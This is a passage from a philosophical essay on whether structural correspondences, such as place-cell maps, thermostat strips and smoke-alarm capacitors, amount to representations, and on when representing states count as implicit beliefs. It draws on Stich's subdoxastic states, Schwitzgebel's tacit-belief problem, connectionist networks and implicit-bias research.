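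In *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers in the absence of global place field remapping*, Widloski and Foster (2022) moved the barriers and goals in an arena between sessions. Replay sequences in the rats' place cells then followed new routes around the barriers, although most of the cells still fired in the same places as before. This supports structural correspondence. It is also some evidence of detectable error, because the rats revised a structure that no longer fitted the arena, but they may have done so on seeing the barriers, without first making a mistake.

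The clearest evidence for use in the target's absence comes from *Volitional activation of remote place representations with a hippocampal brain–machine interface*, by Lai and colleagues (2023). They connected rats' brains to a virtual-reality arena through a decoder that estimated in real time which place the hippocampal activity corresponded to. A rat could move itself or an object to a goal in the arena by activating the pattern for a distant place. The rats were using these patterns to achieve something, which firing at rest would not show.

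Each of the four conditions therefore has some support, though from different experiments and partly from different species. There is strong evidence that place cells have a map-like structure and that animals use the cells. The evidence is weakest for the claim most important to Shea's theory, that animals use the links between cells because those links match distances. This claim still rests partly on inference from models of how rats plan.

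### Structures that are not spatial

Similarity is another relation a brain could exploit. Suppose two neurons fire at rates of 10 and 40 when someone sees one face, 12 and 38 for another, and 45 and 5 for a teapot. If we plot each pair of rates as a point, the two faces are about 3 units apart, while the first face and the teapot are about 49 apart. Paul Churchland argued that such distances, calculated over many neurons, are central to how mental representations work.

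Shea warns that the existence of this pattern doesn't show that a brain uses it. Better evidence comes from a 2014 study by Charest and colleagues, in which people judged how similar various objects were. The peculiarities of each person's judgements matched peculiarities in that person's brain activity. If people make such judgements by comparing patterns of brain activity, and feedback has rewarded them for judging correctly, the distances between patterns represent similarities between objects.

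Quentin Huys and colleagues looked for an inner structure of causes and effects in experiments that Shea also describes. Participants moved among six boxes by pressing a left or right button, and each press won or cost them money. They had to learn by trial how the presses connected the boxes. They then made three to five choices in a row. Their choices suggested that they worked through possible sequences in advance but stopped considering a sequence when it involved a large loss. From one box, people tended to overlook the best sequence of three moves, which began with a loss of 70 pence but gained 50 pence overall.

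This mistake would be hard to explain unless people search some inner model of how the boxes connect. However, the experiments don't show which neural relation stands for the connections. Shea therefore presents the case as an example of how a brain could exploit a correspondence with causal structure, not as proof that it does.

### Behaviour without an obvious task

In a symposium on Shea's book, Robert Rupert objects that cognitive science doesn't mainly try to explain success and failure. People refuse to eat fudge shaped like faeces even when they know it is fudge, and they throw broken can-openers across the room in frustration. Psychologists will surely appeal to representations to explain this behaviour, but it is hard to say what task these people are performing.

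The objection matters for implicit belief because people often invoke implicit attitudes to explain behaviour that conflicts with what someone sincerely says. The fudge case may not be a serious problem for Shea, because disgust plausibly has the task of keeping people away from contaminated food, a task natural selection would have stabilised. The inner state behind the refusal could therefore misrepresent the fudge as contaminated. The can-opener case is harder for him. Shea offers his conditions as sufficient for content, not necessary, so he can allow that the state behind the throw also has content, but his theory would not explain where that content comes from.

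## Do structural accounts withstand their critics?

Philosophers who defend structural representation usually want to use it to distinguish inner maps, which represent, from detectors such as a gun's firing pin, which only pass on an effect. Critics doubt that there is any such difference, and some doubt that either maps or detectors have content.

### Detectors have structure too

Philosophers usually class a thermometer as a detector, but it also meets the definition of structural correspondence, because its mercury levels match the temperatures. Morgan (2013) argues in *Representations gone mental* that the same is true of detectors in general, and that they are therefore structural representations.

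The order of a thermometer's levels matches the order of the temperatures they indicate, even when it has as few states as a simple detector. Suppose we take a thermometer with a mark for every degree and rub out marks, so that a reader can only tell which marks the mercury is between. With four marks left, it distinguishes five ranges of temperature, and higher levels still go with hotter ranges. With one mark left, at 38 degrees, the match is coarser, but the higher level still goes with fever and the lower with no fever. Morgan compares a car's oil light with its fuel gauge. Both measure something, but the light has fewer states. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue in much the same way that detectors and structural representations differ in degree, not in kind.

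Defenders also require the system to use the match between inner and outer structures, but theories of detectors have a similar requirement. For Randy Gallistel, an inner system represents an outer one if their structures match, the outer one causes the variations in the inner one, and the match guides behaviour towards the outer one. For Dretske, likewise, a state represents something only if it guides behaviour because it responds to that thing. Anything that responds reliably to something also matches it, at least coarsely, so Morgan finds no real difference between the two theories.

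Both theories count the circadian clock as a representation. The clock is a chemical rhythm of about 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with day and night. Neither theory counts the clock of a Somali cavefish that evolved in the dark for millions of years. That clock's 47-hour cycle helps run the fish's metabolism but doesn't follow anything outside the fish.

Plants have circadian clocks as well, so on this view structural representations aren't distinctively mental. Morgan suspects that people think otherwise because they have something more sophisticated in mind, such as the mental models we use to remember a holiday or plan one.

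Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, reply that a detector can have structure that plays no part in how well it works. They imagine a thermostat whose metal strip bends so that its shape at 33 degrees is closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34. A map scrambled in this way would be useless, but they say the thermostat will still work just as well, provided that each shape occurs at its own temperature and sets the furnace correctly.

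The reply works for vervet alarm calls, which the monkeys don't compare with one another, but it is less convincing for thermostats. In a simple thermostat, the furnace runs whenever the tip of the strip is on one side of a fixed contact. Suppose the contact is at 10 millimetres and the furnace should run below 20 degrees.

| Room | Ordinary strip | Furnace | Scrambled strip | Furnace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
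| 17° | 8.5 mm | On | 8.5 mm | On |
| 19° | 9.5 mm | On | 17 mm | Off (wrong) |
| 33° | 16.5 mm | Off | 9 mm | On (wrong) |
| 34° | 17 mm | Off | 16.5 mm | Off |

Repairing the scrambled thermostat would require giving each position of the tip its own switch, which would turn the device into a look-up table. So an ordinary thermostat does depend on the order of its strip's states, though it uses that order only to sort them into two groups.

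Nirshberg and Shapiro instead answer that the scrambled states still match the temperatures once we have the right key to how the device uses them. But some key exists for any set of distinct states, for the reason Newman gave against Russell, so finding one doesn't show that the device uses the match.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish systems by what controls them. They think detectors work like someone who knows the way across a city and reacts to each landmark, turning left at the church and right at the second crossing. They think structural representations work like satellite navigation guiding a stranger, who depends on what happens inside the device. The device can also plan a trip for next month. However, Artiga, in *Understanding Structural Representations*, points out that circadian clocks can run correctly for some days without external input. A plant's clock is thus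 partly controlled from within, and its usefulness depends on how well it matches the day.

Morgan is therefore right that having a structure doesn't separate maps from detectors. Systems do differ in how much they use the relations among their states, but this difference is a matter of degree and is found in plants and simple machines, not only in minds.

### The smoke alarm

If detectors are structural representations, perhaps detectors represent after all. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, draws the opposite conclusion:

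- Detectors fail Ramsey's demand, because they are mere causal go-betweens.
- Some detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions: structural correspondence, guidance of action, use in the target's absence and detectable error.
- Meeting those conditions is therefore not enough to satisfy Ramsey's demand.

Facchin chose Gładziejewski's account because it seemed the most demanding one available.

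Most of the argument supports the second premise. Facchin agrees with Morgan that every detector matches what it detects, and appeals to order in time to show that systems also exploit a match. If a room warms from 17 to 20 to 25 degrees, the thermostat's strip must take the corresponding shapes in the same order, or the thermostat will malfunction.

For the other two conditions, Facchin turns to robots. One had to keep a moving target in view. When the target was out of sight, a noisy artificial neuron fed its output back into itself and made the robot spin in search of the target. Another robot had networks that compared sensory input with the input that the rest of the system predicted, and the mismatch drove its motors. This robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze, although it had no causal contact with the reward when it set off. Facchin argues that these networks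 met all four conditions at once.

Facchin then imagines a smoke alarm to make the conclusion intuitive. The alarm is on the ceiling, but some fires also produce heavy toxic fumes that stay near the floor, where it can't detect them. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores electric charge while the fire burns and then keeps the alarm ringing for a while. A longer fire produces more fumes and more charge, so the charge matches the amount of fumes even though neither affects the other. Finally, the engineer adds a timer that silences the alarm unless the temperature rises, which corrects false alarms. Facchin argues that the capacitor now meets all four conditions, even though it only powers the bell.

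The appeal to order in time is the weakest step. The strip's shapes come in the right order because each is right when it occurs, and nobody could change the order without making some shape wrong. Nothing suggests that the order itself has any further effect on the system. A system that used the order would, for instance, respond differently to a rise from 17 to 20 degrees than to a fall from 23 to 20.

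The capacitor is a better example, though perhaps not of what Facchin intended. Its charge drains while the ventilation clears the fumes, and the engineer must choose a capacitor that runs down at about the right time. The charge could arguably be called a very crude model of the fumes, for use when the alarm can't detect them.

Lee and Calder offer three replies. First, defenders could add a fifth condition, though Lee and Calder admit they know of no good candidate. Second, defenders could describe the existing conditions more finely or treat them as matters of degree, so that a map rich enough for planning a route is a representation to a much greater degree than a strip of metal. Third, defenders could accept that a few elaborate detectors are representations. Lee and Calder note that Facchin's examples have several features that a single neuron firing at a stimulus lacks, so accepting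 them wouldn't make everything a representation.

Facchin objects that the timer doesn't change how the capacitor works, and asks how adding it could turn the capacitor into a representation. But whether something represents can depend on what surrounds it. For example, the caterer's seating plan changed from an instruction to a record without any change in the cards.

Accepting the elaborate detectors therefore seems the best of the three replies, but it weakens the usual defense of structural accounts, which relies mostly on the likeness between inner structures and ordinary maps. Defenders who disregard the intuition that a capacitor is just a battery can hardly appeal to the intuition that a hippocampus is like a map.

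### Five ways to use a structure

Artiga thinks critics and defenders often talk past each other because "using a structure" can mean several things. He distinguishes five definitions of structural representation, each stricter than the one before.

| What the definition adds | An example that meets it |
|---|---|
| The system uses single states, which occur at the right times thanks to the match | A cell in a cricket's ear that switches on at a bat's ultrasound |
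| It also uses the relations among the states | A bee's learned link between yellow and nectar |
| Some component responds to those relations | Neurons that detect when other neurons fire in step |
| The system performs several mathematical operations on the states | An insect's comparison of its current view with a stored snapshot |
| It can do so without being driven by current input | A rat's place cells |

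To tell the first two apart, Artiga asks what would happen if the match between relations got worse while the individual states stayed reliable. Suppose the cricket's cell normally fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and a drug raises this to 100 times. If the cell still switches on only for ultrasound, the cricket will escape from bats as often as before, so the relation between the two rates doesn't contribute to its escape.

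By contrast, the link a bee learns between a color and nectar is useful because it matches a lasting link in the world. If a child paints all the flowers in a garden pink, the bees there will learn to link pink with nectar, and they will do badly when the paint wears off. Bees near a field of sunflowers will learn to link yellow with nectar and go on doing well, because the flowers stay yellow.

When someone sees a yellow circle beside a green square, different parts of the brain process the colours and the shapes. On one hypothesis about vision, the cells for "yellow" and "round" fire in step, and other neurons detect this, which indicates that one object is both. The relation would then have an effect of its own, as Shea's theory requires, but it would always indicate the same thing, that the features belong to one object. An insect that returns to food by comparing views does more, because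 it has to calculate how much its current view differs from the stored one.

Artiga poses a dilemma. The two weakest definitions include the cricket's cell and the bee's pair of linked detectors, which is far more than defenders want. The stricter definitions exclude these, but then the features they add may be what makes a mechanism a clear case of representation. Structure may contribute nothing, since simple detectors have matching structures too. The added features also don't seem to go together in nature. For instance, a circadian clock can run without outside input, but that doesn't mean it has a component that responds to relations among its states.

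Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's account of planning suggests a partial reply to the critics. A rat that plans a route at rest will find food only if its place cells fire in an order that matches a real route. If the links between the cells were scrambled, the rat could still plan, but its plans would be useless. Structure is therefore necessary for successful planning, though it isn't sufficient, since simple detectors have it too.

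The complaint that the features don't go together is harder to answer, and it may be better to accept it. In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley argues that structural representations are just analog representations, a family that includes liquid thermometers and clocks with hands. In *Structural and Analog Representation*, Maley aims to extend an account of the simpler cases to maps. This provides a single category, but it makes maps closely related to thermometers. Miłkowski argues in a Polish paper, *Szaleństwo, a nie metoda*, that Gładziejewski shouldn't claim that only structural representations are genuine.

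Artiga has a good case against the idea that one special kind of mechanism represents because of its structure. Shea's theory of content is less vulnerable to this objection. It roughly fits the third definition, but it also allows simple correlations to give states content, so it doesn't need all representations to be structural.

### Does content explain anything?

The content of an internal state seems to play no part in causing behavior. If an electrode triggered a frog's visual state with no fly present, the tongue would still shoot out, because the firing causes the movement whatever it represents. The same problem applies to structures. If someone glued a thermostat's strip in place, the furnace would still depend on the strip's position and not on the temperature.

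Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that a match explains success, even if it doesn't explain individual movements. They adopt James Woodward's account of causation, on which one thing causes another if, in suitable circumstances, changing only the first would change the second. For example, a rat might have an inner map showing food on the left or on the right of a T-shaped maze.

| Map shows food | Food is | Rat turns | Result |
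|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | Eats |
| Left | Right | Left | Goes hungry |
| Right | Left | Right | Goes hungry |
| Right | Right | Right | Eats |

The map alone determines which way the rat turns, but whether the rat eats depends on the match between map and maze, since each map leads to food in one maze and not in the other. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski add that a closer match helps only up to a point, because a map with too much detail would take too long to use.

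This is a good answer to the charge that correspondence is idle, but it applies equally to detectors. A frog catches flies only if its visual state coincides with their presence. The answer also doesn't show that correspondence is content. Facchin points out that a gun works properly only when its firing pin's position matches the trigger's, and few people would conclude that guns contain representations.

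Facchin's other counterexample is less convincing. Unrealistic optimism seems to be good for mental health, so some beliefs, which are surely representations, apparently help people because they are false. But a belief can help with one thing and hinder another. Someone who overestimates how far they can swim may be more cheerful as a result, and still fail to reach the island they are swimming to.

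Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that correspondence ever yields content. According to Lee and Calder, Hutto and Myin hold that content appears only with shared norms by which people can judge whether something is right or wrong. Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Hutto have applied this view to structural representation. They accept that structural matches help cause success, and that we can use a match to make true or false claims. But they argue it doesn't follow that the structure itself has content that could be true or false.

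A house key illustrates the critics' point. The heights of its notches match the lengths of the pins in its lock, and a badly cut key won't turn. A locksmith can call the key accurate or inaccurate, but the key doesn't represent the lock as being any particular way.

Lee and Calder reply that when we call a rat's map accurate, we pick out a real relation between the map, the arena and the rat's success. We do the same when we explain how tourists get around London with an Underground map. If critics insist that content needs more than this, Lee and Calder are willing to call what the rat has "schmontent" instead, since science would lose almost nothing that matters.

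That is probably right about neuroscience. The example of the key shows that a match isn't enough, even when it explains success. But a key works by pressing on the pins, while a rat's place cells can guide it towards a well it has no contact with, which makes the cells much more like a stand-in for the arena. Whether being a stand-in amounts to having truth conditions is still disputed, and it is hard to think of an experiment that would settle the question.

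Frances Egan's view is less sweeping. As Facchin explains, Egan holds that the representations in a computational process represent mathematical objects, namely the inputs and outputs of the function the process computes. On her view, when we say they are about flies or places, we add a gloss that helps us connect the mathematics with the behaviour we wanted to explain.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski present their causal account as an alternative to views of this kind. It shows that part of the explanation is independent of us, because matching structures helped rats find food long before anyone had a theory about it. But when two descriptions of what a state matches explain success equally well, as they do for Shea's charger-seeking machine, the choice of content does look like our own gloss.

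### Which objections reach implicit belief?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't claim that implicit beliefs belong to a special structural kind, so they could accept everything Morgan says. They could also reject Facchin's premise that detectors never represent. However, a thermostat contains a strip that corresponds to the room, and the strip's curvature correlates with the room's temperature. Unless they add a further condition, their formulation implies that the thermostat has an implicit belief about that temperature.

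Artiga's complaint about unclarity applies to them as well, since "systematically correlate" could mean any of the first three definitions in Artiga's list. If the typist has only a separate habit for each letter, she meets the first definition but not the second, so the formulation doesn't settle whether those habits would be enough for an implicit belief about the keyboard's layout.

Hutto and Myin's objection is the most serious, because a belief must be capable of being false, and "schmontent" that can't be false isn't enough for belief. English speakers share norms for the word "bat" and will correct Sita if she misuses it, so the objection might seem weaker in her case than in the typist's. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the meanings of words depend on speakers' attitudes, so they can say that Sita's attitudes get their content from those norms only if they can explain the norms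 without appealing to what speakers already believe.

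## When does a representing unit count as a belief?

An inner unit could have content without being a belief. A thermostat's strip may represent the temperature of a room, but hardly anyone would say that the thermostat believes the room is cold. People also have many inner states that carry information and help to produce beliefs without being beliefs themselves. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, calls these states subdoxastic.

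### States cut off from reasoning

One of Stich's examples comes from an experiment by Bela Julesz. Each eye sees a grid of 100 by 100 cells, coloured black or white at random. When the two grids are identical, they look flat. When the experimenter shifts a patch of one grid sideways, the patch seems to float in front of the rest or behind it, depending on the direction of the shift. Viewers believe that some dots look nearer than others, but they can't say why. Their visual systems must measure the mismatch between the two retinal images, yet we wouldn't normally say the viewers have beliefs about their retinas.

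Eckhard Hess showed men two copies of a photograph of a woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched copy, but most couldn't point to any difference.

Stich thinks two features of beliefs are missing in these cases. The first is access. If cooperative adults believe something, they will normally say so when asked, and the thought will come to mind even if they keep quiet. The second is what he calls inferential integration, a belief's ability to combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose a speaker's brain uses a certain rule of grammar, and she comes to believe that if English has this rule, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. She won't conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but a linguist who also believes that English has the rule probably will.

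Subdoxastic states are also isolated from the testimony that can produce beliefs. A trusted optician could convince someone that a dot falls slightly nearer the nose on the left retina than on the right, but no amount of testimony would put the person's visual system into the state that represents this difference.

The photographs are a harder case, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them. Stich answers that asking would have made them form a new belief, whereas a question about your mother's maiden name retrieves a belief you already had. He also points out that the men's state was isolated. If one of them had noticed that the retouched copy also had larger earlobes, he would have been unlikely to conclude that several features were larger.

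We seem to use cues such as texture and overlap to infer how far away things are. Gilbert Harman held that whatever serves as a premise in an inference is a belief, so he counted even stimulations of the retina as beliefs, though perhaps no sentence could express their contents. Stich agrees that vision may involve inference, but he thinks that states other than beliefs can take part in it. He also thinks we can easily say what a state in early vision represents, and that the difficulty arises only if we insist that the viewer *believes* it.

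### Testing the correspondence account

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's formulation seems to count the states in Julesz's experiment as implicit beliefs. Units in the visual system correspond to places on the retinas, and their activity varies with the mismatch between the images. Viewers can't put this information into words, but it affects their behaviour, such as how far they reach for things. By this standard, anyone with normal vision would have implicit beliefs about retinal geometry.

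Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to acknowledging the problem in a footnote, where they say it is hard to distinguish attitudes that people are conscious of but can't express from truly inaccessible states, which belong to the brain's workings rather than to the person. They don't offer a way to tell the two apart.

A natural remedy is to add conditions on how the system uses the units.

| State | Guides behaviour | Combines with other beliefs | Available to report |
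|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between retinal images | Yes | Hardly at all | No |
| Size of the pupils in a photograph | Yes | Hardly at all | Perhaps, if someone asks |
| The typist's keyboard layout | Yes | Only after she moves her fingers | Only after she moves her fingers |
| Mother's maiden name | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Everything in the table guides behaviour, so guiding behaviour can't be enough to make a state a belief. Requiring integration with other beliefs excludes the retinal states, but it probably also excludes the typist's representation of the keyboard layout. If someone tells her that the letter to the left of J opens a safe, she can't conclude that H opens it until she has wiggled her fingers. This is more like noticing the pupils when asked than like recalling a maiden name. By Stich's standard, she has a subdoxastic state that can give rise to a belief on request.

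Sita does better, because what she knows about the word combines easily with her other beliefs. If someone tells her that the names of flying mammals score double in a word game, she will see at once that "bat" does. But she could also tell anyone who asked that "bat" is a word for a flying animal, so the belief she reasons from may be explicit. This is awkward for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, since the evidence that Sita has a belief about the word is also evidence that the belief is not merely implicit.

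Stich suspects that access and integration usually go together for a reason. A later discussion with the same title as his paper, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who has access without integration. This person is disposed to judge that a principle of syntax is true, and believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. It seems natural to say that this person believes the principle and reasons badly. If so, access matters more than integration, which weakens the case for crediting the typist with a belief.

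However, everyone fails to draw some obvious conclusions, and integration comes in degrees. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that philosophers tend to overestimate the sophistication of the states behind what we say and underestimate that of the states behind our other behaviour. Both kinds of state meet Stich's standard imperfectly, so both are candidates for belief. The typist's representation of the layout might then count as a belief to some extent, but the retinal states would still fall well short.

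### Does each belief need its own unit?

The number of beliefs people have also poses a problem. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*, imagines that Cynthia knows there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end. She would agree with any of these if asked, and would be surprised to learn it was false. But she can't have a separate stored representation for each.

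Hartry Field, William Lycan and Mark Crimmins were among the philosophers who discussed this problem between the late 1970s and the early 1990s. The usual solution was to distinguish core beliefs, which are stored, from tacit beliefs, which follow quickly from them. If Cynthia has stored only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she can quickly work out that there are fewer than five. Since she knows that Lucky Lager is cheap, she can also work out that there is cheap beer in the fridge.

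Schwitzgebel thinks this solution concedes too much. If believing something normally involves having a representation with that content, the solution leaves hardly any belief normal. Even without the endless series of numbers, Cynthia's beliefs about the beer in her fridge can vary in place, price, brand, number and container, among other things. Nine such variables with ten values each give a billion combinations. Storing just 1 per cent of them would take ten million representations.

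The solution also seems to give people beliefs they don't have. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, because 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. But most people who know the rule surely didn't believe this about 112 before they did the sum. They were only disposed to come to believe it. There is no obvious cutoff for how quickly someone must be able to reach a conclusion for it to count as something they already believe.

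Contradictions make this worse. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction by a short proof, so a person with two conflicting stored beliefs would arguably have a tacit belief in everything. But people may keep such beliefs apart. David Lewis once believed that a street in Princeton was roughly parallel to a nearby railway, that one ran north–south, and that the other ran east–west. He presumably used different beliefs on different occasions and never put all three together. Keeping the beliefs apart blocks the proof, but then whether someone has a tacit belief depends on which stored beliefs they can use together, as well as on how quickly the conclusion follows.

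Finally, Schwitzgebel objects that no evidence shows which of Cynthia's beliefs are stored. She might have stored the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the belief that there is Lucky Lager there, both, or neither. Defenders of stored beliefs can answer that inference takes time, so people should confirm a stored belief more quickly than a derived one. Schwitzgebel doubts that experimenters could separate this delay from the time it takes to understand the question. His doubt seems reasonable in the beer example, but less so for a conclusion that takes several steps to infer.

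### Do maps escape the problem?

The correspondence account doesn't need a representation for each belief, because its units stand for things rather than propositions. Cynthia might have something like a mental map of her fridge, with four marks for bottles in the part that stands for the door. That one map would represent that there are fewer than five bottles, that they are in the door and that none is on the top shelf. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a map of the solar system could similarly represent all the facts about how many planets there are.

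Maps avoid one of Schwitzgebel's objections. The same four marks represent both "fewer than five" and "fewer than six", so we don't have to ask whether Cynthia has stored the first and derived the second. But maps still have the problem with 112. A map with 112 dots represents a collection that can't be divided into three equal groups, yet someone with such a map in their head needn't believe this. They might not even believe that there are 112 dots until they count them.

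Maps therefore explain how a mind could store so many contents compactly, but they don't determine which ones the person believes. That seems to depend on what the person can readily do with the map. Cynthia believes there are fewer than 100 beers because she would say so at once and wouldn't bother to clear space for 100. Dispositionalists think that having such dispositions is all there is to believing it.

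### Beliefs with no unit of their own

Dennett's chess program raises a different problem. It habitually gets its queen out early, but it stores nothing that quickly leads to the advice to do so, so it doesn't have even a tacit belief in the sense that Field and others discussed.

Cummins describes two ways such a habit might arise. Suppose the program considers its least valuable pieces first and turns to a more valuable one only when it finds no good move. Its designer was thinking mainly of the later stages of the game, so it scores aggressive moves highly. Few such moves are available in the opening, so the program reaches the queen much sooner than the designer intended. Alternatively, the program might use poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board, which good opponents would exploit so that only the queen could protect its knights. Here the habit depends partly on the opponents,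 and the program might lose it if they played differently.

The correspondence account implies that the program has no implicit belief about its queen in either case, because no unit has this content. That seems right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a philosopher who credits the program with a belief just because it behaves as if it had one is close to accepting dispositionalism.

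Cummins contrasts a novice and an expert at repairing appliances. The novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start, and infers that she should check the plug. The expert has a rule of checking the plug whenever an appliance won't start. If the expert merely follows this rule without representing it, then on Cummins's view she doesn't believe it. The two could therefore act differently when a battery-powered radio won't start. The novice's belief gives her no reason to look for a plug, but the expert would look for one if she followed only the rule.

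Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, describe a system in which the contents seem to have no separate places. They trained a neural network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to judge the truth of 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Training adjusted the network's weights (the strengths of the connections between units) and biases (numbers added to each unit's total input) until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

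The network also gave correct answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which it had not been trained on. But no weight or unit stored any single proposition, because each weight and unit contributed to many answers. When Ramsey and colleagues trained a second network on the same propositions plus "Fish have eggs", it differed from the first in many places, and they could not identify any part of it as the added proposition.

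They argue that this conflicts with our ordinary idea of belief. We think that Henry could wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Or suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. He could conclude from either fact alone that the butler is lying, and we assume that the question of which he used has an answer. In the network, it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition rather than another led to a given output.

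When the first network processed "Dogs have fur", the pattern of activity in its hidden units was (21, 75, 73, 12), which differs from its patterns for other propositions. Such a pattern might be a belief, but Ramsey and colleagues object that beliefs last for years, while a pattern lasts only as long as the network is processing the proposition. They also argue that a belief can't be a lasting disposition to produce the pattern, because the same weights underlie all such dispositions, so one can't be causally active while the others are inactive.

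They conclude that if human memory works like these networks, there are no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them. There is some reason to doubt that memory works this way, since Henry can learn where his keys are from a single remark, while the second network needed training on the whole set of propositions. They concede that someone might discover separate coding hidden in the weights, which would seriously undermine the argument.

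The argument threatens the correspondence account less than it threatens a theory of stored sentences. The network treated cats like dogs in a new case, presumably because it had learned that both have fur, paws and fleas. If its hidden patterns for cats and dogs were similar for this reason, they might correspond to the animals even though no part of the network stored "Cats have legs". But the patterns would then be more like concepts than beliefs, which would leave open what the network believed about cats.

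### Dispositions or representations?

Dispositionalists would answer this question by looking at a system's dispositions rather than inside its network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of Rudolfo, an alien who comes to Earth and becomes a tax lawyer, football fan and Democratic activist. He files returns by 15 April, and most of us would say he believes they are due by then, even if we had no idea what was inside his head. If surgeons later found nothing like a map or a sentence there, we would probably be astonished at how he worked, but we might still say he had believed it.

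The usual objection to dispositionalism is that no belief is tied to one particular behaviour. Someone who believes it will rain will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas help. A citizen of Moscow in 1937 might think Stalin's purges wrong and never show it. Schwitzgebel and other recent dispositionalists can accept both points, because they define belief by dispositions to reason and feel as well as by outward behaviour. The Muscovite still condemns the purges silently and feels disgust at the news.

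Dispositionalism also allows belief to develop gradually. A small child who says "Daddy is a doctor" may understand almost nothing by it, but may understand a great deal by adulthood. It is hard to say on which day in between the child came to believe it. If belief requires a stored representation, there should usually be such a day, but dispositionalists can say that for a time the child had only part of the pattern of dispositions that makes up the belief.

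Representationalists such as Eric Mandelbaum think that dispositionalism leaves out what most needs explaining, the mental event that triggers a disposition. A fragile glass breaks only when something hits it. Likewise, a person disposed to fetch an umbrella goes to the cupboard only when something happens in their mind. Representationalists say that the person's representation of the rain becomes active.

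Representationalists can also point to cases in which the form of a belief matters. People told to pick the spades and clubs out of a pack of cards work faster and make fewer mistakes than people told to pick out the cards that are neither hearts nor diamonds, although both groups must pick the same cards. If the second group's representation of the task contains negations, that would explain why it is slower. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort more slowly, but this only repeats the result.

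Some changes of belief are surprising. In 1959, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students a boring task, then paid some of them to tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. The students later rated how enjoyable the task had been, from −5 to +5. Those paid $20 gave it an average of −0.05, those paid $1 gave it 1.35, and those who had told no lie gave it −0.45. Festinger argued that people feel uncomfortable when their thoughts conflict. A student who had lied for a dollar had little excuse, and could feel better by deciding that the task had been fairly enjoyable.

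Representationalists take this to show that beliefs are inner states with effects of their own, which psychologists can discover. Dispositionalists can agree that representations caused the students to change their ratings and still deny that the representations *were* the beliefs. Similarly, a car is roadworthy because of its brakes and tyres, but being roadworthy isn't the same as having those particular parts.

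Representationalists better explain how people come to sort cards slowly or change their minds about a boring task. But Rudolfo's case suggests that belief doesn't require a particular inner structure, and Stich's examples show that an inner representation isn't sufficient for belief. The correspondence account is therefore more plausible as a theory of what produces implicit beliefs in people than of what such beliefs are.

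### Implicit bias as a test case

People who sincerely say that all races are equal sometimes act as if they were not. Psychologists often study this with the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as quickly as they can. Many white participants are faster when white faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do. The question is whether this difference comes from a belief.

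On one view, implicit bias comes from an association, a link between two ideas like the one that makes "salt" bring "pepper" to mind. Such a link doesn't describe salt or pepper, so it can't be true or false. Tamar Gendler calls the states behind implicit bias "aliefs", automatic reactions that don't respond to reasons as beliefs do. Mandelbaum defends a rival view, that people with implicit biases have stored propositions, which respond to evidence and enter into inferences even when the people are unaware of it.

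Thomas Mann and Melissa Ferguson reported evidence for the second view in 2015. Their participants read that a man called Francis West had broken into his neighbours' houses, and implicit tests then showed a negative reaction to him. Next they read that the houses had been on fire and that he had gone in to rescue children. Over seven experiments, participants' implicit reactions became positive and were still positive three days later. New information did not reverse the reaction if it left the meaning of the break-ins unchanged.

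An association between West and something pleasant could explain a more positive reaction, but it doesn't explain as easily why the new facts had to change the meaning of the old ones. However, the reversal required participants to think about what they were reading, so the test may have measured an explicit belief about West. If so, it doesn't show that they also had an implicit one.

Other results suggest that implicit attitudes are harder to change. In 2006, Aiden Gregg, Beate Seibt and Mahzarin Banaji found that people quickly formed an implicit preference for one imaginary group over another, even when they were only asked to suppose it was better. Later information changed what they said about the groups but didn't readily reverse this preference.

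In 2016, Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine ways of reducing implicit racial preferences on 6,321 people. All nine worked immediately, but none still had an effect several hours to several days later. This seems to count against the view that people had revised a belief, although some of the methods, such as asking people to imagine that a white man attacked them and a Black man rescued them, gave them no evidence for revising one.

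The tests are also too imprecise to settle much about individuals. In 2017, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues found that people's scores on implicit tests taken a month or two apart had an average correlation of 0.54, compared with 0.75 for similar questionnaires. In a 2013 review of earlier studies, Frederick Oswald and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.15 between racial bias on the Implicit Association Test and measures of discrimination, so the scores accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in those measures. A score can also reflect how easily someone switches between tasks, which is unrelated to race.

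It is also unclear whether people lack access to these attitudes. When Adam Hahn and colleagues asked participants to predict their results on five such tests, the predictions were surprisingly accurate. By Stich's standard, this counts in favour of classing the attitudes as beliefs.

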